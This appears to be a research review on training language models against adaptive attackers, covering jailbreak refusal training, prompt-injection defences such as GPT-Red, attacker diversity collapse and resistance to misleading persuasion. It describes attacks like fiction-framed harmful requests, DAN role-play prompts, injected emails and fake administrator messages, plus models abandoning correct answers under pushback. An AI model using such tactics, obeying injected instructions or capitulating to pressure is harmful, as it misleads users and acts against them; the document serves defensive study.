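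In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

The last part of the test checks that the target still accepts corrections. A single flip rate can't measure this because it counts corrections and capitulations alike, as *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports the two separately. When its two models were right and a user pushed back, they switched to a wrong answer 41.8 and 43.1 percent of the time. They reached the right answer only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of the time when they were wrong and met the same pushback. Training should lower the first pair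 of rates without lowering the second.

### Moving and fixed attackers in refusal training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, compared the two kinds of training on refusing harmful requests. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both the defender and an attacker that disguises requests. The rewards resemble those in Wen and colleagues' experiment. For comparison, Liu and Jiang's team trained other copies only as defenders, on a fixed set of requests.

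The table gives results for both, in percent, with the fixed set first. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a collection of prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. All the versions in the table were also trained on ordinary chat examples, which protect the quality of their conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed, fixed / moving | DAN attacks that succeed, fixed / moving | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered, fixed / moving |
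|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 / 53.9 | 32.8 / 33.0 | 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 48.9 | 21.4 / 22.2 | 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 / 37.2 | 10.4 / 10.6 | 98.8 / 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 / 21.4 | 23.0 / 23.9 | 94.1 / 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed | 43.2 / 24.0 | 45.2 / 39.6 | 89.4 / 80.6 |

On WildJailbreak, training against an adaptive attacker produced a better defender than training on fixed data for all five models, by 4.5 to 19.2 points. On DAN, the two methods scored about the same, except for the Llama model without safety training. The adaptively trained defenders also answered fewer harmless requests in every case, so a little of their advantage may come from refusing more. Without the chat examples, the gap on WildJailbreak was wider (51.4 against 27.2 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model), but both versions lost about two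 fifths of their score on a test of chat quality.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the fixed data, which Liu and colleagues call a static attack dataset, seems from their description to have consisted of plain requests, such as an undisguised request for malware. If so, only the self-play defender saw disguised requests during training, and a fixed collection of disguised requests might have closed much of the gap. Self-play also generated 50 percent more training examples.

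All the attacks in the table are fixed. Liu and colleagues also tested their defenders against three methods that adapt to the model under attack, but compared them only with the untrained models, so we don't know how the defenders trained on fixed data would have done. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training lowered the success rate of one adaptive method, PAIR, from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. It lowered the success rate of another, X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns, only from 76 to 66 percent.

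Wen and colleagues' safety experiment had a better control, an attacker frozen after its warm-up. Training against this fixed attacker led to fewer successful attacks than training against the adaptive one, but more refusals of harmless requests. So we can't assume that training against an adaptive attacker always lowers the attack success rate more than training against a fixed one.

When Liu and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed defender, the attackers used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of their attacks. No tactic exceeded 30 percent when the defender kept learning. A developer who trains an attacker against a frozen model and saves its messages may end up with a narrow dataset, and testing the fixed approach with that dataset would understate how well it can work.

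### Hostile instructions in retrieved content

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker slips into text an AI system processes, such as an email that tells an agent to forward the user's tax documents. Yang and colleagues trained agents to ignore such instructions and finish the user's task. Their attacker is a language model, GLM-5.2, which adapts by searching while its weights stay fixed. For each task, it records which positions, methods and messages have worked against the current defender and tries more variations of the promising ones. It favours attacks after which the agent behaves normally for several steps before going wrong. The defender then trains on the successful attacks, and the attacker searches again.

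This experiment does include a fixed set of real attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

| Training | Attacks that succeed, percent | Tasks completed without an attack, percent | Tasks completed safely under attack, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 63.2 | 43.2 |
| Imitation of good examples only | 14.4 | 45.6 | 41.9 |
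| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 9.7 | 70.4 | 76.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on searched attacks | 4.2 | 77.9 | 83.1 |

Most of the improvement came from training on fixed attacks, which removed 26.7 points of the original 36.4-point failure rate. The adaptive search removed another 5.5 points, more than half of the failures that remained. The agent became more useful at the same time, which suggests that it was not simply being overcautious.

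The training curves suggest why the fixed set stops helping. Its attacks worked 40.4 percent of the time at first, 4.5 percent after three rounds and never by the end, so the later rounds had little left to teach. When Yang and colleagues froze the defender instead, the attacker's success rate climbed from 27.3 to 66.2 percent. With both sides adapting, it fell from 29.4 to 3.2 percent over ten rounds. (These curves can't show which defender is stronger, because each one faced different attacks.)

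Two other sets of attacks adapt to whichever model is under test, so they come close to a fresh opponent. They succeeded against the finished defender 8.1 and 12.4 percent of the time, about two and three times the rate on the standard test. The best rival defence let through 18.9 and 17.5 percent, but it differed in its training method as well as its training attacks. Yang and colleagues give no results on these sets for their own fixed-attack version, which would be the most important comparison. They use defenders with only 7 and 8 billion parameters and leave larger models to future work.

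### Reports from OpenAI

OpenAI has trained automated attackers on a much larger scale. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to target a browser agent, which acts on web pages for its user. The attacker tries a draft injection in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the draft. One of its emails led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on such attacks and had released the new version to all users of the browser by December 2025. It published no success rates from before and after the training, and it doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

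In a more informative experiment, published in July 2026 as *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a small model from the GPT-5 series separately against three attackers. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt. The second was also frozen but could test its attacks on the defender and improve them before submitting one. The third learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out from training.

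This design separates two meanings of "adaptive": revising a message after seeing how the defender reacts, and learning from many past attempts. Learning added a benefit that revision alone did not. The result is less conclusive because Wallace and colleagues don't show that the three runs used equal compute. The held-out tests may also favour the winning run. In the team's later evaluation, five of the six benchmarks of this kind contain attacks written by GPT-Red, the attacker they trained.

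The GPT-Red experiments support the finding from Self-RedTeam. An attacker trained alone became good at beating the defender it practised on but worse at beating others. Even self-play with one defender often led to a narrow range of attacks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6. One GPT-Red attack imitates the model's own reasoning in a search result, so that the model mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own reasoning. GPT-5.1 withstood 5.2 percent of these attacks and GPT-5.6 withstood 95.9 percent. The training used only the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the stronger ones. When GPT-Red could query the finished model and refine its attacks, fewer than 4 percent of its indirect injection attempts succeeded. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), written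 for a general audience, the training did not affect the model's normal abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

These figures are impressive, but they are weaker evidence for co-training than they seem, because GPT-Red had finished its own training before it wrote the attacks for GPT-5.6. The two models did not learn against each other. GPT-5.6's training resembles that of the third copy in the fair test, which learns from the saved messages of a skilled opponent. The figures suggest that a trained attacker is a very good source of data, but they don't show whether the attacker has to keep learning while the final model trains.

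GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so GPT-5.6 was often tested against an attacker it had already faced in training. Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition provide an independent check, although they were fixed in advance. GPT-5.6 withstood all of them, apart from one case that the researchers found the grader had misjudged. OpenAI has not reported training a new attacker from scratch against the finished GPT-5.6, nor has it reported training a version of GPT-5.6 on the same number of attacks from an untrained source.

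### How much of this applies to beliefs

An agent can resist prompt injection by following a rule to take instructions from the user and not from a web page, without judging whether the instructions are good. A target in an argument has no such rule, because the user who is pushing back may be right. The safety experiments test for overcaution by checking that models still answer harmless requests and finish their tasks, but none tests whether a model accepts a true statement that contradicts what it has just said.

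Some of the tactics are the same, though. GPT-Red persuaded an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents by adding false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Persuaders that argue about facts invent authorities in much the same way. Fixed data also has much the same limit whatever the subject, because a target that has learned to reject every argument in a collection learns nothing more from it.

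An adaptive persuader would therefore probably expose misleading arguments that a fixed set misses, and a target could probably learn to resist many of them. There is much less reason to expect the target to stay open to correction, which depends on the reward and the mix of messages. The safety experiments hardly test these factors.

Evidence from tasks closer to factual question answering is mixed. The gains from Zhu and colleagues' training with false documents could come from the additional training as well as the attacker's adaptation. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that a simple baseline can be hard to outperform.

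### Letting the target think first

Enabling a model's thinking mode, in which it reasons before it answers, takes less effort than any of this training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested three models with a switchable thinking mode: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B. They used multiple-choice exam questions that the target model had already answered correctly. Thinking lowered the persuasion success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning. Asking models without such a mode to think step by step helped less.

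The same experiments found that padding can make persuaders more successful, a weakness in the target that training might fix. In one comparison, persuaders succeeded 46.3 percent of the time with the argument alone and 65.8 percent with their reasoning attached. When Zhao and colleagues replaced that reasoning with random tokens of the same length, the rate was still 61.6 percent, and when they repeated the conclusion many times, it reached 70.9 percent. A newly trained persuader would probably discover this quickly. But some persuaders, like the one Han and colleagues trained, are penalized for length and repetition, which discourages padding. A target trained only against such a persuader might never learn to resist it.

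Zhao and colleagues always placed the correct answer at option A and the persuader's at option D. Reversing the positions changed the rates but not the overall pattern across models. They also did not test corrective persuasion on these questions. This is a larger gap because Lee's experiment with longer replies showed that more room to reason does not always make a model firmer.

Reasoning models still abandon correct answers under pressure. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) challenged several of them for eight rounds and traced the reasoning behind each change of answer. Some models dropped a correct answer after a question that contained no new information. Others adopted the wrong answer a user suggested and then found reasons for it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models gave up correct answers after generic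 expressions of doubt or appeals to authority.

Other simple changes can backfire. Huang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence with each answer, because people hold an attitude more strongly after repeating it. Robustness fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

Reasoning and adversarial training can also work together. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by self-play with and without private reasoning, leaving out the extra chat examples both times. The version that reasoned answered 85.2 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, and the other answered 52.8 percent, but the reasoning version also let more attacks through. If the same holds for beliefs, reasoning might help a target tell a clumsy but correct objection from a misleading one. The fair test should therefore let every copy reason, so that it measures what training adds to reasoning.

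### Cost

Reported compute ranges from a few hours on one machine to one of the largest training runs of its kind. Liu and colleagues trained on four H200 processors. For Llama-3.1-8B, self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes on the fixed set. That is 47 percent longer, close to the 50 percent increase in training examples. With the chat examples included, the two methods took almost the same time for Llama, and self-play took about 15 percent longer for Qwen2.5-7B. These times are short partly because the same weights are used for both roles.

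A full run by Yang and colleagues took about 14 hours on eight A100 processors. The attacker's roughly 2,000 calls to GLM-5.2 cost only about 20 dollars, so nearly all the expense was in running and training the defender. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. These reports do not show how much robustness a developer would lose by spending a tenth as much.

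A developer doesn't have to pay for a new opponent for every target model. OpenAI used GPT-Red and its precursors to test and train a series of models. A persuader could be reused in the same way, since its skill carries over between models. A developer who needs only the saved messages could spread the cost over even more models.

Thinking requires no training run, but it uses extra processor time on every reply. Yang and colleagues' training run used 112 processor-hours. If one such processor generates 2,000 tokens a second and thinking adds 1,000 tokens to a reply, the same processor time would cover thinking in about 800,000 replies. If the two methods gave equal protection, training would use less processor time for a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day, and thinking would use less for a research group that asks a few thousand.

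## Overfitting to one persuader's style

A target can become very good at resisting the persuader it trains against and still be almost as easy for anyone else to mislead as before. This happens because a persuader rewarded only for success repeats whatever works, so its messages become similar. The target then learns to recognize those messages by their tone, length or cited sources, without getting better at weighing arguments.

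A small advantage is enough to make the messages grow alike. Suppose a persuader starts by using invented citations half the time and faulty calculations the other half. Citations succeed 40 percent of the time and calculations 30 percent. As a simplification, suppose that each round of training makes a style's share of new messages equal to its share of the last round's successes. The odds of a citation then grow by a third each round, and after ten rounds they are

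$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 17.8,$$

so about 95 percent of the messages contain an invented citation. Calculations still work 30 percent of the time, but the target hardly ever sees one.

Suppose a target trains against this persuader and learns to reject any message that cites a study. A user asks the target what causes most stomach ulcers, and it answers stress. The user objects that Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published a study in 1984 linking ulcers to a bacterium. The study is real and the correction is right, but the target keeps its wrong answer because the message cites a study. The same target gives in to a faulty calculation that Saturn's day is shorter than Jupiter's, because the calculation cites no study. Corrective messages in the training mix would discourage this rule only if some of them cited studies.

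Defences against prompt injection have learned rules of this kind. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested models that developers had fine-tuned on fixed collections of attacks, in which the hostile instruction often comes late in the prompt. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Before the fine-tuning, Llama-3 refused 4 percent of the second questions. After one type of defence training, it refused 90 percent of them but only 6 percent of the first questions. Adding a single word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", also increased false refusals, while adding a comparable technical term did not.

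### AdvGRPO

The most detailed evidence that attacks become less varied during co-training comes from work on refusing harmful requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) introduced AdvGRPO, which applies group relative policy optimization to both attacker and defender. The attackers, Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first trained alone against GPT-4.1, which also acted as the judge. In co-training, a trained attacker faced Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, and the two took turns training every 10 steps for up to 500 steps.

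The judge gives each of the defender's replies three marks from 0 to 10: $a$ for how well it serves the harmful objective, $c$ for how harmful it is, and $d$ for how detailed it is. The attack score is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

The attacker receives this score plus a smaller reward for the quality of its own prompt. Half of the defender's training consists of harmful objectives, on which it receives $1-\mathcal{A}$. The other half consists of harmless requests, on which it receives $ad/100$, so it can't maximize its reward by refusing everything.

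The strongest attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model that could spread its attack over several turns, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on about 90 percent of the harmful requests in two collections, up from about 60 percent before training. It succeeded 82.0 to 92.5 percent of the time against three models it had not trained against.

The next table gives the defenders' results in percent. The first four columns show the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last two show the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the model answered. HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. AdvGame is an earlier co-training method that uses preference optimization.

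| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

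AdvGRPO's defenders also kept their general abilities, staying within two points of the untrained model on tests of knowledge, truthfulness, reasoning and following instructions.

With the larger attacker, successful attacks fell by more than 90% on WildGuardTest but by only about 40% on DAN's role-play prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender struggled with DAN because the attacker it trained against used few kinds of attack. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

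The attacks had become repetitive. When the researchers sampled eight attacks per objective from a trained attacker, almost all presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. For example, when the attacker was asked to obtain instructions for identity theft, it described a novel whose protagonist needs to understand every step.

### Two remedies that kept the words varied

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of making the attacks more varied. Both work on *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the attacker is about its next token:

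$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when the attacker is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

One remedy adds a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens, which usually determine the attack's approach, whenever average entropy falls below a set level. The other, OPEFO, instead reweights the tokens in each update so that those raising entropy and those lowering it balance out. The table compares attackers after 200 steps of training.

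| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Average distance between attacks on one objective | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attacks that succeed, percent | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |

With the bonus, the attacker used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but every attack still hid the request inside a harmless piece of fiction or professional work. The bonus also lowered its success by ten points, and a slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. With OPEFO, the attacker still wrote about thrillers.

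Neither remedy addresses the cause, because entropy measures variety in wording rather than strategy. An attacker that is equally likely to begin with a thriller, a crime novel or a dystopian novel has high entropy at that point, but its only strategy is fiction. The attacker still earns the most reward from whichever strategy works most reliably.

### Tava's measurements

Tava reproduced the narrowing with a different defender, Phi-4-mini, in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026). The attacker was again a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

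After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 test requests. An encoder, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers, then measured how far apart the attacks were in meaning and wording. *Attack Diversity Retention* (ADR) compares these distances with those at the start:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks on request $b$ after update $u$. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their variety.

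The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, but the attacker still became more successful. Its first attempt worked on at most 4 percent of the test requests before training and on 58 to 85 percent by the end. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14 percent of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63 percent in the last three.

Counting the kinds of framing can miss part of the narrowing. In the third run, hypothetical framing accounted for only 32 percent of successes at the last update, and three other kinds were still common. But ADR had fallen as far as in the other runs, because attacks with the same framing had become more alike.

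The size of the decline is less certain than the close agreement of the three runs suggests. In two of them, variety first rose well above its starting level. Attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar encodings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Training ended early, after a check showed results already below the 0.75 threshold, which makes the statistical tests somewhat too favourable. The experiment had no comparison with a frozen defender, so it could not show whether co-training caused the narrowing. It also did not test the defenders against other attackers.

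A follow-up from the same month, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), supplied the frozen defender.

| Condition | ADR after 12 attacker updates | ADR after 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender also learns | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Defender also learns, attacker learns at half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Training the defender delayed the narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues had found more varied tactics when the defender kept learning, but the eventual narrowing here suggests that such an advantage may be temporary. Each condition had only one run, so the evidence is limited. Two of the runs already differed by 0.16 after the second update, when their set-ups were still identical. The defender's updates were also small, so more training might have had a larger effect.

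Tava thinks the reward is the most likely cause of the narrowing. In all 72 attacker updates of the original runs, the successful attacks, which the update reinforces, were more alike than the full set of attacks they came from. New attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others. By the end of the run in which both sides learned, more than 80 percent of the attacker's messages opened with the same four words.

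### Rewarding novelty

If the reward is the cause, the most direct remedy is to change it. A developer could pay the persuader

$$r = s\,(1 + \lambda n),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the message succeeds and 0 if it fails, $n$ is its novelty on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the persuader now uses citations almost exclusively, so that a citation has a novelty of 0.1 and a calculation 0.9. With the earlier success rates, citations earn $0.4 \times 1.05 = 0.42$ on average and calculations earn $0.3 \times 1.45 = 0.435$. The persuader now has a reason to use calculations more often, until they become common and lose their novelty. A failed message earns nothing however novel it is, so the persuader can't collect the bonus by writing nonsense.

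In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a term that favoured diversity slightly lowered an attacker's success on familiar kinds of objective, but raised it on unfamiliar ones and made the successful attacks more varied. With other training settings, the same term made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

The definition of novelty matters more than the size of the bonus. *PIPETTE* (2026), on prompt injection, reports that attackers can satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. It instead rewards attacks that use strategies not yet in a running record. *CoFiBreak* (2026) also rewards variety in strategy and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best competing method. But its list of strategies is fixed during training, so it can't reward a kind of attack that isn't on the list.

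For a persuader that argues about facts, such a list might include invented sources, faulty calculations, true but misleading statistics, and appeals to common belief. A persuader that cited ten made-up institutes would then be counted as using one strategy.

### Several persuaders, several targets

Another remedy is to train the target against persuaders from different model families. Llama and Qwen persuaders start with different tendencies, so they may learn different tactics, and the target then gets less reward for a rule that defeats only one of them. They may also learn the same tactic, since the target's weaknesses help determine what works. There is no direct evidence that mixing families produces a more robust target.

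There is better evidence that training against varied targets makes a persuader more versatile. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They then tried each successful attack on the other defenders. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

Cheng and colleagues tested their courtroom persuaders on a more realistic mix of simulated decision-makers. Llama-3.1-8B shifted beliefs by 0.44 on average after training against varied decision-makers, compared with 0.26 after training only against ideal reasoners. Qwen-2.5-7B showed a similar gain, but Mistral-7B did slightly worse. A developer could similarly train the persuader against several open models as well as the target.

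### Past persuaders and fresh starts

A pool of past persuaders guards against forgetting and cycling, but it contains only the styles those persuaders used. If each persuader starts training from the previous one's weights, the pool may contain many variations of one style.

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) deal with this by restarting the attacker. They train the attacker against a chatbot, fine-tune the chatbot to refuse the attacks found, and return the attacker to its original weights. The old attacks no longer earn much reward, and the restarted attacker hasn't been trained to use them, so it has to find different ones. The final defender trains on the attacks from all the rounds.

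They tested this on four chatbots with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average share of attacks the chatbots withstood, across a range of attack methods, for each attacker used to generate their training data. The third attacker learns to produce each attack in proportion to its reward, so in principle it keeps using less successful attacks too.

| Attacker that supplied the training data | Attacks withstood, percent |
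|---|---|
| No training | 39.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9 |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | 91.0 |
| Sampling in proportion to reward, with Active Attacks | 99.7 |

The novelty reward barely helped, while repeatedly changing the chatbot and restarting the attacker removed most of the remaining failures. The method used only 6 percent more computation than the attacker alone. These attacks are meant to provoke toxic or otherwise harmful replies from small models, so the near-perfect result may not carry over to arguments about facts.

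### Quality-diversity search

A *quality-diversity* search looks for the best example of each of several kinds, rather than the single best overall. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, applied it to persuasion in a system called DebateQD. They began with 35 short instructions for a debater, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and deliberately inept persuasion. One of the deception instructions is to invent data.

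Two copies of a model then argue for opposite answers to a question about a story, each following one of the instructions. A judge that has not read the story picks the winner. After each tournament, the system discards the weaker half of each family, except in the inept family, where it discards the stronger half to check that the selection works. A language model then writes new variants of the survivors. This continues for 20 generations.

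Instructions compete for survival only within their own family, so a successful trick can't eliminate the other families. In one run, rationality led for most of the generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. Had all the instructions competed in a single population judged only on winning, the deceptive ones might have replaced the rest.

For comparison, Reedi and colleagues had a model write the same number of instructions from examples, without any selection. DebateQD's instructions won more debates and were more varied, with an average distance between instructions of 0.366 compared with 0.296. But two different instructions can still lead to similar arguments. The search also never changes a model's weights or trains a target to resist. A developer could give the evolved instructions to a persuader during co-training, but whether this would produce a more robust target is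 untested. The seven families, like a list of strategies, also leave out whatever their designers did not think of.

### Arguments written by people

Human-written arguments come from outside the training loop, so the persuader's reward has not shaped them. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose, but did not test, adding varied attacks from other sources to the defender's training, which could help even if the attacker stays narrow. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red beat human attackers on a set of given scenarios, but note that people may think of kinds of attack that it never generates.

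But such collections are small and have the same limits as any fixed dataset. A developer could train on arguments by some of the writers and test on arguments by the rest.

### A table of targets against persuaders

A developer can detect overfitting by testing every target against every persuader, including persuaders the target did not train with. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested pairs of game-playing agents this way. In a simple game of laser tag, agents that had trained together scored an average of 30.44. Agents from separate training runs averaged 20.03 when they played each other, 34.2 percent less, even though all the runs had used the same settings. Two other games showed no such loss, so the problem depends on the task.

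The figures in the next table are invented. The first three columns show how often misleading messages flip a correct answer, in percent. The last shows how often the target accepts a true correction that cites a real study.

| Target | Persuader that uses citations | Persuader that uses calculations | Unseen persuader | True corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61 | 59 | 56 | 74 |
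| Trained against the citation persuader | 4 | 58 | 55 | 9 |
| Trained against the calculation persuader | 60 | 6 | 54 | 70 |
| Trained against both | 12 | 15 | 19 | 68 |

The target that trained on citations looks like the best of the four when tested only against its own training partner. Against the other persuaders, it does almost the same as the untrained target, and it has stopped accepting true corrections that cite a study. The target that trained against both persuaders does somewhat worse against each of them but also resists the unseen one. A persuader that beats none of the targets, including the untrained one, is probably weak, so resistance to it is little evidence of robustness.

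Yun and colleagues compared their attack method with a simpler version that doesn't change chatbots or use restarts. They tested each version's attacker against a chatbot trained on the other version's attacks. The full method's attacker succeeded 31.28 percent of the time, while the simpler version's attacker succeeded only 0.07 percent of the time.

The table shows that a target has overfitted but not which feature it has learned to reject. The developer can find out by changing one feature of a message at a time, as Li and colleagues did with trigger words. For example, the developer could send the target the correction about stomach ulcers with and without the 1984 study. If the target accepts the correction more often without the study, it has learned to distrust citations.
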